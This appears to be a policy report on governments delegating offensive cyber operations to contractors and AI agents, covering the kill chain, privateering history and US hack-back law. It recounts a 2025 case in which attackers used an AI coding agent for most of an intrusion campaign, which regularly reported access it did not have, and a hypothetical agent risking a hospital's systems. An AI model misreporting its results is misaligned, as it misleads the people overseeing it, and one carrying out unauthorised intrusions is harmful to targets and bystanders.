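# Delegating Offensive Cyber Operations to Private AI Companies: Accountability, Escalation and International Norms

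## What offensive cyber operations are, and how a state can hand them to a company

An offensive cyber operation means entering, spying on or disrupting someone else's computer systems without the owner's permission, for the purposes of a state or a company. Intelligence services run such operations to steal secrets, armed forces to prepare for or fight wars, and police forces to break up criminal groups. Governments have long bought the tools for this work from private firms, and some now let firms do the hacking too. In the United States, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, set up a programme of private operations against foreign criminal groups. AI models can now do much of what a human hacker does, so when a government hands an operation to a company, the company's software may in practice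 carry it out.

The usual reason for delegating is a shortage of people. US Cyber Command, the military's command for computer network operations, had a little over 6,000 people in its 133 mission teams when *Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain* (La Rue, 2022) argued for giving contractors more of the work. The Pentagon had set that size in 2013, before it adopted a policy of constantly confronting adversaries online. Some experts say China has ten times as many cyber personnel, according to *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations*, a Breaking Defense report on a US Senate bill. The demand comes from an ambition, described in the same report by Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, to break into everything a president might one day want to attack. Lin says Cyber Command clearly cannot do all of that.

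### The stages of an operation

Suppose a state wants to be able to shut down a server abroad. Its hackers first choose the target by learning which machine matters and who runs it. They then look for a weakness, such as an outdated program, a reused password, or an employee who will open an attachment. They use the weakness to get in and install software that lets them return after the machine restarts or the password changes. They can now collect information, and an espionage operation goes no further. If ordered to, they disrupt the server, for instance by wiping the disk or locking out the users.

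The standard model of this sequence is the "cyber kill chain", which researchers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It has seven steps. Reconnaissance and weaponisation (building the malicious code) come before launch; delivery and exploitation are the launch itself; installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives" follow inside the target's network. The intruder has to succeed at each step to reach the next. The model is tidier than most real intrusions, and La Rue concedes that it may not describe every successful hack or show which steps cost the most. Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, treats the kill chain as a framework that shapes what security professionals see as a threat. The model is still useful for discussing delegation because, in practice, the US has divided the work of contractors from that of officials at a particular point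 in the chain.

Breaking Defense reports that gaining access to a well-defended target can take months or years. The hackers must then map the network, prepare a tool that fits it, and keep their foothold hidden until someone gives the order to use the tool, which may come years later or never. Meanwhile, the target's administrators install updates, any of which may close the hole the hackers rely on. Maintaining access takes steady, skilled labour, and it is the part of the work that former US commanders would most like to pass to contractors.

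Some operations are faster. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, draws on a meeting of thirty experts from government, industry and universities at Dartmouth College in October 2025. Many of the operations those experts described need no "zero-day" (a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) and can rely on stolen passwords or a criminal's own badly configured server. Such openings appear without warning and close quickly, and the experts thought private firms were much better than government agencies at using them in time. So firms can offer a state quick operations against careless targets as well as long ones against hard targets.

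Three kinds of operation follow from the stages:

- An access operation gets into a system and keeps a foothold there, without yet disrupting it.
- A surveillance operation secretly collects information from a system that the hackers have entered.
- An effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or the data on them.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. The White House memorandum defines surveillance and effects but has no separate category for access. Breaking in counts as surveillance if its main purpose is to collect information, including information for use in a later effects operation. Even some temporary disruption counts as surveillance, provided that nobody intends it to cause physical effects or impair the system's use. The target may classify the same operation differently. Lin compares an access operation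 to North Korea digging a tunnel into South Korea and sending no troops through it, which is certainly unfriendly, though whether it is an attack is a legal question. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel of Cyber Command, considers such access closer to a minor trespass than a burglary.

There is also a trade-off between surveillance and effects, because an effect tends to reveal the foothold behind it, and the target then shuts the intruder out. In an example from DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, an agency with a set of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) worth ten million dollars may well prefer a year of intelligence to one disruption.

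### Five steps of delegation

A state can hand over more or less of this sequence. The scale below runs from the least delegation to the most.

1. *The firm sells tools.* It supplies exploits, spyware or a complete hacking package, and officials pick the target and carry out the operation. This is an old and large trade: DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus put Cyber Command's budget for "cyber weapon payloads" at about $161 million for the year to September 2025.
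2. *The firm sells access.* It breaks in, or sells a product that does so, and passes the way in to the government. When police buy a phone-unlocking tool from the forensics company Cellebrite, they get into the phone without ever owning the flaw that the tool relies on. The government remains what DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus call the "trigger-puller", since it decides what to do once inside.
3. *The firm supplies staff who operate under official command.* Its employees sit beside officials, work to the government's plan and carry the agency's legal authority.
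4. *The firm runs operations on its own infrastructure with state approval.* The 2026 memorandum belongs here: a participating company may propose an operation, but it needs written approval for each one before it acts. So does a pilot scheme in the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. That scheme covers only gaining and maintaining access, under Cyber Command's authority and with direct oversight by government personnel.
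5. *The firm acts on its own initiative under a licence or immunity.* The historical model is the letter of marque, a state's licence to attack enemy shipping for profit. The modern proposal is hack-back, in which a company breaks into the systems of whoever attacked it.

The steps on the scale differ in who makes the decisions. At step 4 a firm may suggest a target, but an official must approve it. At step 5 the state sets the terms in advance and the firm decides when to act. A hacker with neither approval nor a licence falls outside the scale. In 2022 an American security researcher took down North Korea's internet for a few days after North Korean hackers had targeted him. The FBI tracked him down and reprimanded him, according to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus. According to Breaking Defense, Russia and, to a lesser extent, China use private hackers unofficially, without openly commissioning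 them, which lets the government deny its part.

### Hands on the keyboard

American officials and contractors use the term "hands on keyboard" for whoever issues the commands in a live operation against a target. When a firm only sells tools, an official issues the commands. When a firm sells access, its own employees may issue them until the firm hands that access over. From step 3 upwards, the firm's employees can conduct the operation itself.

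By most accounts, the United States kept this work for government personnel. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026) describes it as reserved for uniformed members of the military, even when a contractor supplies the exploit. La Rue likewise found that firms were mostly limited to reconnaissance and weaponisation, though they sometimes took part in exploitation. La Rue thought a company that advertised "full-spectrum" cyber services was probably analysing malware and looking for flaws rather than sending code into an adversary's network.

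US administrative law treats some tasks as "inherently governmental", meaning they are so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may perform them. A Pentagon instruction includes the cyber side of combat among these tasks, and defines combat as deliberate destructive or disruptive action against another state's military objectives or against other armed actors. It gives no explicit guidance on quieter operations that fall short of force. Several of the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense made a similar distinction. They said that gaining access may be open to contractors, but that only a government body should cause effects, because these can amount to an act of war.

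The other obstacle is criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes unauthorised access to computers a crime. It exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but does not mention their contractors. La Rue argues that the exemption extends to a firm working under a government contract, just as nobody would prosecute an arms manufacturer for making missiles that a private citizen may not possess. La Rue acknowledges, however, that the missile statute expressly exempts contractors and the CFAA does not. The firm's employees would therefore be relying on a plausible interpretation of the law, and could face criminal charges if it is wrong. La Rue thinks the exemption would not cover hack-back or privateering, because the tie between firm and government is too loose, and that Congress would have to change the law to allow them.

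Sources disagree on how strictly agencies observed the custom. Participants at the Dartmouth meeting said that contractors already sit with officials and conduct operations, "with varying levels of oversight", which is step 3 and contradicts the Institute for Security and Technology's account. The Dartmouth speakers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their claim, but the group included current and former officials who would be in a position to know. The accounts may differ partly because the Institute was describing the military, while the Dartmouth group also had intelligence agencies and the police in mind. The FBI, for example, recruits informants who hack under its direction. The two accounts are easier to reconcile on step 4, where a firm runs operations from its own machines, because the Dartmouth participants were describing contractors who work inside government operations.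 Before the memorandum appeared, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called authorising companies to conduct operations an unprecedented departure from US military convention.

### AI agents and the delegation chain

The rule about the keyboard assumes that a person is sitting at it. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the "scaffolding", turns that text into commands, runs them, and returns the results to the model, which then chooses the next step. An agent told to break into a server might scan it, list the programs running there, look up a known flaw in one of them, try to exploit it, and move on to another flaw if that fails, without a person typing any of the commands.

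In 2025 China-linked groups used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. Csernatoni and Pawlak call this the first publicly reported large-scale operation with AI assistance. The attackers built on Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and according to IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. People supervised it by choosing the targets, reviewing its findings and approving the next move. They also had to check its results because, as Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* notes, it regularly reported access it did not have or presented public information as a discovery.

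Agents improved quickly after that. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI help on hacking tasks did not do measurably better than people without it, and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people with no special expertise. A firm that wants to offer operations to a government may soon need far fewer hackers than the contractors of 2022 did.

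When a state delegates an operation, authority passes down a line of institutions and reports pass back up it. With AI in the picture, this delegation chain runs:

legislature → executive → agency → contractor → model developer → AI agent

The legislature makes the law and approves the funding, the executive sets the policy, the agency approves the operation, and the contractor runs it. The AI agent reports its actions to the contractor first, and the agency then receives the contractor's version. If nobody checks the agent's report early on, an error like those in the 2025 campaign can reach the legislature.

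An AI company can enter the chain in three roles. A *model developer* trains the underlying model. It may never see the operation, but its training and terms of access affect what the agent can and will do. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser on its own. An *agent builder* adds the scaffolding and tools that turn a model into a hacking agent. The start-up Twenty does this kind of work. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reported that it had contracts worth up to $12.6 million to help military hackers automate their break-ins. An *operator* runs the agent against real targets, which makes it the contractor in the chain. One company may hold several of these roles,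 and may hold them unwillingly. In 2025 Anthropic was both model developer and agent builder for an operation it did not want to support.

### The hospital server

In a hypothetical case, a ransomware group, criminals who lock up their victims' files and demand payment to release them, runs its attacks from a cloud server rented in a third country. A firm working at step 4 proposes to disable the server. A government agency approves in writing, and the firm assigns the task to its AI agent. Cloud providers commonly run several customers' systems on one physical computer, and this computer also runs a hospital's systems. The hospital will notice nothing if the agent shuts down only the group's share of the computer, but if the agent brings down the whole computer, the hospital's systems will go down too, in a country whose government did not approve the operation.

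When a government approves an offensive cyber operation and a company carries it out with an AI agent, who is accountable: the official who signed the approval, the company that ran the agent, the companies that built the agent and trained its model, or the state they all acted for? Who can stop the operation from spreading through the cloud provider's machines or escalating into a dispute between governments? And what will other states copy once they have seen it done?

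## Privateering: a state licence to attack for profit

For about six centuries, governments issued letters of marque, which licensed private shipowners, called privateers, to attack foreign shipping and keep what they took. Privateering left a long record of what happens when a state authorises firms to attack and lets them decide when and whom to strike. Since 2025, members of the US Congress have proposed reviving the practice for hackers.

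The letter of marque began as a remedy for private wrongs. A medieval merchant robbed by a foreigner could ask his king for permission to recover the loss from the robber's countrymen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025), "marque" was permission to cross the border and "reprisal" was permission to use force, and the two merged because claimants usually wanted both. Governments later used the letters for their own wars. A country with a small navy could send armed merchant ships against an enemy's trade, and the owners paid for the ships and made their money from what they captured. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant such letters in the same clause as the power to declare war.

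### How the licence worked in 1812

When the United States went to war with Britain in June 1812, its navy had 16 ships. The British navy had 98 in the Americas and 555 elsewhere, according to figures from the historian Wade Dudley cited in *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic* (Ross, 2012). But Britain also had more than 20,000 merchant ships that privateers could attack. Congress included the power to issue letters of marque in the declaration of war, and eight days later it set the terms in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*.

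To get a commission, a shipowner applied in writing, giving the ship's name, size, armament and crew numbers, and the name and address of everyone with a share in it. The government therefore knew whom to pursue if something went wrong. Kert (2021), in *'True, Publick and Notorious'*, explains that the commission covered one named enemy and a single cruise of three to six months, and that it lapsed if the ship changed its captain, name or owner.

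The owners then had to post a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men. They would lose the money if the crew broke American law, a treaty or their instructions. Two guarantors with no stake in the ship had to back the bond, which gave them a reason to check whom they were vouching for. But the sum was small compared with the possible gains. Kert values a single British prize, the *Hopewell*, at $150,000, so the bond alone would hardly have restrained a captain who had the chance to seize a rich neutral ship.

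The President gave the captain written instructions on how to behave, and officials could check his conduct against his journal. He had to record every ship he met and every prize he took, swear to the record before a customs officer, and hand it over before he could sail again. Naval officers and American consuls abroad could demand to see it. A captain who falsified it forfeited $1,000, half of it to the informer. Crewmen who committed crimes faced the same trials and punishments as sailors in the navy.

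A privateer's crew could not open or sell a captured ship's cargo at sea. They had to put a few men aboard and sail the prize to an American or friendly port, where a prize court decided whether the capture was lawful. The case was formally against the ship, since its owners were seldom there to defend it. A judge, sitting without a jury, compared the ship's papers with its crew's sworn answers to a standard list of questions. If the ship was enemy property, he "condemned" it, which gave the captor legal title. If it was not, he could order its return, and he could make the privateer's owners and captain pay damages if they had lacked probable cause for the capture. Simple cases took three or four weeks.

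The prize court restrained privateers more than any other part of the system, because a captor could not lawfully sell what he had seized without its judgment. Kert says the process tended to favour the captor, and few losing owners appealed. Still, Steigelman, in *The Promise and Perils of Prize Law*, credits prize courts with helping to develop international law, since their rulings affected relations between states as well as the owners involved.

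After the auction, the privateer's owners and crew split the proceeds equally unless they had agreed otherwise in writing. Two per cent of the net sum went to a fund for widows, orphans and the wounded. A privateer that recaptured an American or friendly ship from the enemy had to return it to its owners in exchange for a reasonable payment called salvage.

### What the privateers achieved

The system put privateers to sea quickly. The Baltimore privateer *Comet* received its commission eleven days after the declaration of war, sailed on 12 July and took its first prize on 26 July, according to a Cato Institute paper. By Kert's count, just over 600 American privateers sailed under at least 1,172 commissions and took roughly 1,470 prizes, while the navy took about 160. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Yes Privateers Mattered* (2014) puts the navy's total at about 250 and the privateers' somewhere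 between 1,200 and 2,000. Insurers at Lloyd's of London counted 1,175 captures by December 1814, but the British had already recovered 373 of those ships. Kert thinks about one prize in three reached port.

Privateering cost the US Treasury very little, since it paid for neither ships nor crews and collected customs duties on the captured goods. The harm to Britain is harder to establish. Dudley's estimates of British merchant losses run from 6.3 to 25.8 per cent, and Ross thinks the lower figure is nearer the truth. The historian Jerome Garitee, whom Ross cites, believes those losses helped persuade Britain to make peace. Kert gives more weight to the British blockade, which privateers could not break and which helped cut American exports from $61 million in 1811 to $6.9 million in 1814.

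Ross lists four jobs for a navy: supporting an invasion, resisting one, protecting the country's own trade and attacking the enemy's. Privateers did only the last. They had no reason to try the others, because nobody would have paid them. Congress did try to buy other services, offering $20 for every man aboard an enemy warship that a privateer destroyed and, from August 1813, $25 for every prisoner brought home. Ross draws on Tabarrok's *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers* (2007) to explain the limits of such payments. Privateering was piecework, which suits results that are easy to count. Officials can count captured ships, but they would struggle to put a price on preventing an invasion.

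The government could not order a privateer to sea. Only 27 per cent of the American privateers made more than one cruise. As British convoys and the blockade made prizes scarce, the number of owners applying for commissions fell by about half between 1813 and 1814, although the war was still going on. Privateers also competed with the navy for sailors. They needed larger crews than merchant ships to work the guns and sail prizes home, which pushed up the cost of manning the public fleet.

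### Smugglers, neutrals and pirates

The controls worked better in some places than in others. Along the border between Maine and New Brunswick, merchants on both sides used letters of marque as cover for smuggling, by arranging for a friendly privateer to "capture" their goods. Kert describes the *Lark*, a two-ton open boat that arrived in Portland on the deck of the 140-ton ship it had supposedly taken. The local customs collector did not believe the claim, but he could only recommend that the government revoke the licence. New Brunswick's governor became so tired of false captures that he stopped issuing letters in early 1813. A year later the US Secretary of State refused them to ships with fewer than 20 men.

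Privateers also took ships from countries that were not at war. Most appeals against American and British prize judgments came from Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish claimants, who were nominally neutral and therefore exempt from capture. These seizures were common enough to keep the courts busy, but victims could at least challenge them there. Some disputes continued for decades after the war. In 1814 British warships attacked the American privateer *General Armstrong* in the neutral Portuguese harbour of Fayal, and the legal case took 40 years to settle.

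Benjamin Franklin, who had commissioned privateers as minister to France, predicted in 1782 that their crews would turn to robbery once peace put them out of work. After the War of 1812, according to Crawford, a historian at the US Navy's history office, rebel governments in Latin America issued letters of marque for their wars of independence. American citizens illegally joined the cruises, which led some of them into piratical attacks on countries at peace with the United States. In 1820 a committee of citizens from Baltimore, a port that had sent out many privateers, asked Congress to stop these attacks. Peace societies told Congress that privateering had taught young men to plunder. They were campaigners, but the turn from privateering to piracy also troubled people who had no objection to war. Crawford gives no count of how many pirates had once held American commissions.

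### Why states gave it up

Britain and France agreed not to use privateers when they went to war with Russia in the 1850s, partly to keep on good terms with neutral countries. Britain particularly wanted to discourage the United States from letting Russian privateers operate out of American ports. At the peace congress in 1856, seven powers signed the Declaration of Paris, whose first article reads "Privateering is and remains abolished." The other three articles protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships, and made blockades binding only if they were effective. States had to accept all four articles to join. Forty-five more eventually did, but the United States did not.

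The United States wanted the neutral rights and offered to give up privateering if navies also had to leave private property at sea alone, unless it was contraband (war supplies). Secretary of State William Marcy proposed this as an amendment. President Franklin Pierce had argued in 1854 that a country with many merchant ships and few warships relied on privateers to hit back at a great naval power. If both sides renounced them, only the power with the big navy could go on seizing merchant ships. France, Prussia and others were sympathetic to the amendment, but Britain resisted, and the next US administration suspended the talks.

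The American position shifted with American interests. In 1861, when the breakaway Confederacy was planning to license privateers against Northern ships, Secretary of State William Seward offered to sign the Declaration without Marcy's amendment. He withdrew the offer when Britain refused to treat the Confederacy as bound by the Declaration. In 1961, the United States ratified a UN convention that defined a warship as a ship commanded by a commissioned naval officer. Crawford reads this as implicitly giving up privateering.

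Historians disagree about what ended privateering. Kert points to technology, because a converted merchant ship could no longer survive against a navy with iron hulls, steam engines and heavy guns. Lemnitzer (2014), in *Power, Law and the End of Privateering*, sees abolition as a deliberate British move against the main American weapon in any future war between the two countries. His earlier article, *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), calls the Declaration a package deal in which Britain accepted wider neutral rights in exchange for abolition. In his view, privateering was "no anachronism" and ended because the Declaration closed most of the world's ports to privateers. Tabarrok's piecework argument gives a third reason, that navies had the advantage wherever performance was hard to measure.

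Lemnitzer's account fits the diplomacy best, because American presidents are unlikely to have spent years bargaining over a weapon they thought obsolete. It also has a plausible mechanism, since a privateer that cannot sell its prizes has no income. Ross's figures suggest that captures rose again in 1815 partly because some neutral ports had begun accepting American prizes. Technology would probably have ended privateering eventually, but it does not explain why so many governments signed a treaty against it in 1856.

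### Does the analogy hold for hacking?

The comparison with privateering is appealing because both start with a government that has too few people of its own and a private sector that has plenty. How far it holds depends on whether the mechanisms that kept privateers in check have any equivalent in cyber operations.

The first difficulty is that a disabled criminal server is worth nothing to the firm that disabled it, whereas a privateer could sell a captured ship. Cryptocurrency is an exception, because a hacker can seize, move and sell it. But money in a scammer's account usually belongs to the scammer's victims, so it resembles a friendly ship recaptured from the enemy more than it resembles enemy cargo. Under the 1812 act, the owner of a recaptured ship would have got it back, less salvage. If licensed hackers can profit from seizing coins but not from dismantling infrastructure, they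 will go after coins, just as privateers went after sugar ships and left the blockade to the navy. A government could offer bounties for dismantling servers, but it would need to judge whether a criminal group had really lost its capacity or had simply rented another machine.

A prize court could hold a ship in harbour for a month while the judge read its papers, and then return it. A court could treat seized cryptocurrency in much the same way. Someone would have to hold the coins until the judge had heard every claim, which is technically easy. But if a firm wipes a server, the damage is done before any court hears of it, and much of the evidence about what was on the server may be gone too. A court would have to review disruptive operations like this beforehand, much as it reviews an application for a search warrant.

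Neutrals fare worse in cyber operations than they did under privateering. A captain could stop a ship and check its flag and papers, although both could be false. Criminals rent servers in third countries and break into computers without their owners' knowledge. The hospital whose systems share a machine with a ransomware group is a neutral, but the attacker cannot identify it as one from outside. The hospital may never learn who brought its systems down, in which case it cannot go to court as the Swedish and Portuguese shipowners did.

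Privateers could approach under false flags, but they had to raise their own before fighting, and they left a copy of their commission aboard each prize. The commission distinguished them from pirates, whom any state could hang. It was also supposed to make them prisoners of war if the enemy caught them, but this applied only to ships with 14 guns or more, which excluded about 90 per cent of the American vessels. A hacker who announces himself on entry loses the access he came for. He could leave a signed notice afterwards, as privateers left their papers, so that the victim would at least know which government to complain to. Without such a notice, the target cannot tell a licensed operation from a crime or an attack by a foreign army.

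The bond is the part of privateering that transfers most easily to cyber operations, because it requires only money. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, writes in an essay for Aspen Digital (2026): "Governments command their agents. They bond their licensees." He is referring to the August 2026 memorandum, which allows for a bond of at least $1 million. Whether that programme amounts to privateering depends on how closely officials supervise the work. A bond on its own is a fine with a known maximum, but in 1812 it was backed by a court that could refuse the captor his prize.

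Licensed cyber firms would also compete with the state for labour, as privateers did. Licensing gives existing hackers another choice of employer without increasing their number, so an agency that is short of staff may lose people to the licensed firms.

### The bills to bring it back

Representative David Schweikert introduced the first of the recent cyber bills in August 2025. His office calls it the Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, but the bill's text is titled the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. Scam farms are compounds where criminals force captive workers to defraud people online. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, which deals with hacking much more directly. The table compares both bills with the 1812 law.

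| | 1812 act | 2025 House bill | 2026 Lee–Burchett bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | British ships and goods | Any person or government abroad that the President links to a cybercrime enterprise and an act of aggression | Foreign people or groups that the President blames for cyberattacks and that appear on a public list |
| Bond | $5,000 or $10,000, with two outside guarantors | President chooses the amount | President chooses the amount |
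| Records | Sworn journal, handed in after each cruise | None required | Log kept for five years, with no duty to hand it in |
| Judge of a seizure | Prize court | None named | None named |
| Proceeds | Half to owners, half to crew | Not stated | Up to 15% to the government; the rest unclear |
| Wrongful seizure | Owners and captain pay damages | Not stated | No lawsuit over acts that the letter expressly authorises |

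The 2025 bill is very broad for what its sponsor presents as an anti-scam measure. It would let "privately armed and equipped persons" seize people as well as property anywhere outside the United States, and its definition of a criminal enterprise includes foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service quotes Chief Justice John Marshall's observation in one case that granting letters of marque "would lead directly to war". A licence to abduct a foreign official over a fraud scheme could have that result.

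The 2026 bill limits targets more carefully and forbids holders from knowingly operating against Americans. It covers spying, "information operations", seizing assets and destroying systems, and it permits malware. In December 2025, Lee proposed reviving traditional letters of marque for use against drug cartels. If Congress separately did so, the hackers could also operate on land, at sea, in the air and in space, as far as the President allowed.

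The bill does not make clear how much of the recovered money a holder keeps. The President may take up to 15 per cent of what a holder recovers to pay for bounties. Another clause sends recovered funds not spent on bounties or on rewards for informants to an existing federal fund for crime victims. That could mean the holder keeps at least 85 per cent, or only a bounty. Lee seems to intend the first reading, since he speaks of "splitting the profits with the federal government" in his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026). The bill's stated purposes include returning stolen funds to American victims, but it contains no procedure for victims to claim them, although the salvage rule of 1812 provided one for shipowners.

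None of the bills has become law. The 2025 bill was still in the House Foreign Affairs Committee a year after its introduction. ComplexDiscovery's *A program that does not exist yet* (2026) reports that Lee's bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and Burchett's to House Foreign Affairs. Hardy's *Missed the Marque* (2026) described Lee's bill in September as "going nowhere".

Supporters point first to the scale of the losses. The FBI received about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, and many of the culprits live where American police cannot arrest them. "Our current tools are failing to keep pace," Schweikert says in *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025). The 2026 bill adds that thieves can launder stolen cryptocurrency within hours, well before an ordinary investigation gets going.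 The bills would also give firms permission from Congress, which no presidential order can do. ComplexDiscovery says the ban on lawsuits is the provision a company's lawyers would most want.

Lynch accepts that the government lacks capacity but wants it to build that capacity itself. He argues that a private firm may misattribute an attack and retaliate against the wrong party, and that private retaliation gives adversaries an excuse to license their own hackers. He also points out that police and their foreign partners have already used warrants to break up criminal groups such as Hive and LockBit, with companies helping inside government operations. Those cases show that the slower route can work, but not that it can keep up with a million complaints a year. The argument from speed also has a weakness, because the faster a firm has to move, the less time anyone has to check whose money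 or server it is about to take.

The precedent that supporters cite is weak. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), Schweikert points to a Goodyear blimp that the government supposedly commissioned to hunt submarines off California in the Second World War. Rabkin (2015), in *The Legend of the Privateer Airship and the Currents that Lifted It*, found that the story is false and that the United States issued no letters of marque in that war. According to Crawford, the United States last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *The Case Against Letters of Marque*, which is about ships, contends that the ban has since become customary international law, binding even on a country that never signed the Declaration. A lawyer for the sponsors could reasonably say that a treaty on maritime war does not cover hackers, but that argument would weaken the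 sponsors' claim to constitutional authority, which relies on the maritime tradition.

The ban on lawsuits is the largest departure from that tradition. In 1812 a neutral who lost a ship without good cause could recover damages from the people who took it. Under the Lee–Burchett bill, a foreign hospital would have no claim in an American court if the letter expressly authorised the operation that shut it down. It could still ask its own government to press the matter. The Center for Maritime Strategy recalls that after the American Civil War, Washington demanded compensation for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate raiders built in British yards, which the British government paid instead of the shipbuilders.

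## Hack-back: companies striking back on their own initiative

Hack-back, in which a company breaks into the systems of whoever attacked it, is a crime in the United States, and the White House memorandum of August 2026 did not change that. Despite its title, PostQuantum's *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* explains that a breached company still cannot retaliate on its own initiative. Legalising hack-back would go further than the memorandum, because the victim would judge the evidence, pick the target and carry out the attack without an official's approval.

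### From decoys to break-ins

Many people now use the term more loosely to include decoys on a company's own network and undercover work on criminal forums, according to Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) in *Cyber Offense*. The three lawyers sort these activities by legal risk. As a rule of thumb, they say a company may do most things inside its own network but takes a risk as soon as it reaches outside.

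In one example, fraudsters email a company's finance chief, hoping for a bank transfer. The security team sets up a fake website that asks for the fraudsters' account details and records the location and IP address of whoever logs in. This kind of decoy, called a honeypot, is lawful. If the site also planted a program on the fraudsters' computer to log their keystrokes, the company could be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the wiretapping laws.

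Beacons are harder to classify. A beacon is code hidden in a file. If a thief copies the file, the code reports the copy's location. Representative Tom Graves, who wanted to legalise beacons, told CIO Dive that he saw them as like the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes. The law professor Robert Chesney (2019), in *Hackback Is Back*, says it is not clear that beacons break the CFAA, but companies have avoided using them for fear that they might.

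Court-ordered takedowns reach well outside a company's network, but a judge approves them first. The usual target is a botnet, a collection of computers that criminals have infected and control from a few servers. The company sues the criminals and asks for an order to seize their web addresses or disable their servers. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit took down the Rustock botnet as early as 2011, according to *Is the Cyber Posse a good idea?* (DePeppe, 2026). In 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency order against the servers behind another botnet, Trickbot. The company argued that the criminals had broken copyright, trademark and electronic privacy law, and had injured Microsoft, its customers and the public. In 2025 it used the same strategy against a service that stole Microsoft 365 passwords. The unit's staff also dealt directly with the service's leader, identified him from his cryptocurrency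 transactions, and referred him to international law enforcement.

DePeppe says Google's newer disruption unit has a mandate to infiltrate and dismantle criminal infrastructure. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, has said publicly that this is not hack-back, although the description sounds like it. In 2026 the unit acted against IPIDEA, a network that routes traffic through other people's home internet connections, by seizing dozens of web addresses with a court's permission. On this evidence, both companies' units belong in the category of court-ordered takedowns.

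| Activity | Where the company acts | Who approves it | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Its own network | The company | Allowed |
| Decoy | Its own network | The company | Mostly allowed |
| Beacon | The thief's computer, through a stolen file | The company | Unclear |
| Court-ordered takedown | Web addresses and servers that criminals use | A judge | Allowed within the order |
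| Hack-back | The attacker's computer, or one the attacker has hijacked | Nobody outside the company | A crime |
| State-directed operation | Foreign systems | A government agency | Relies on the CFAA's exception for law enforcement |

### What the law forbids and allows

Under the CFAA, part of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, intentionally breaking into a computer and obtaining information carries up to a year in prison for a first offence, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for commercial gain. Anyone who deliberately damages a computer by sending it code faces up to ten years if the losses reach $5,000 or the damage threatens public health or safety. The law also covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce, so a company that attacks only servers abroad can still break it. The text makes an exception for police and intelligence agencies but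 not for victims who strike back. People who suffer damage can also sue.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2023), lets a company monitor its own systems and run "defensive measures" on them. The company can do the same on another organisation's systems with that organisation's written consent. But the definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys, disables or substantially harms a system whose owner has not agreed, or that gives unauthorised access to it.

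Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* suggests that this wording may leave room for a few private tactics if the government approves them. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) takes the stricter view that even a harmless measure falls outside the 2015 Act if it enables unauthorised access to someone else's system. The guidance does not have the force of law, but it cites Congress's own explanatory statement, so a company would be unwise to rely on the looser reading.

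Companies cannot be sure that the 2015 Act will stay in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A further stopgap runs to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Another lapse would not legalise hack-back, because the ban comes from the CFAA.

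### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Graves, a Georgia Republican, tried twice to create an exception for victims. He introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* in October 2017 and a second version, with the same operative sections, in June 2019. The bill would have exempted beacons from the CFAA if they destroyed no data and opened no back door into the thief's machine. More controversially, it would have given companies a defence against criminal charges for breaking into an attacker's computer.

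This defence was available only to a "defender", meaning the victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" or someone acting at the victim's direction. A company could therefore have hired a security firm to do the work. The defender could break in to gather information for three purposes: identifying the attacker for the authorities, disrupting an ongoing attack, or studying the attacker's behaviour to build better defences. Chesney thought the last purpose almost boundless, since nearly anything on a hacker's computer might help someone design a defence.

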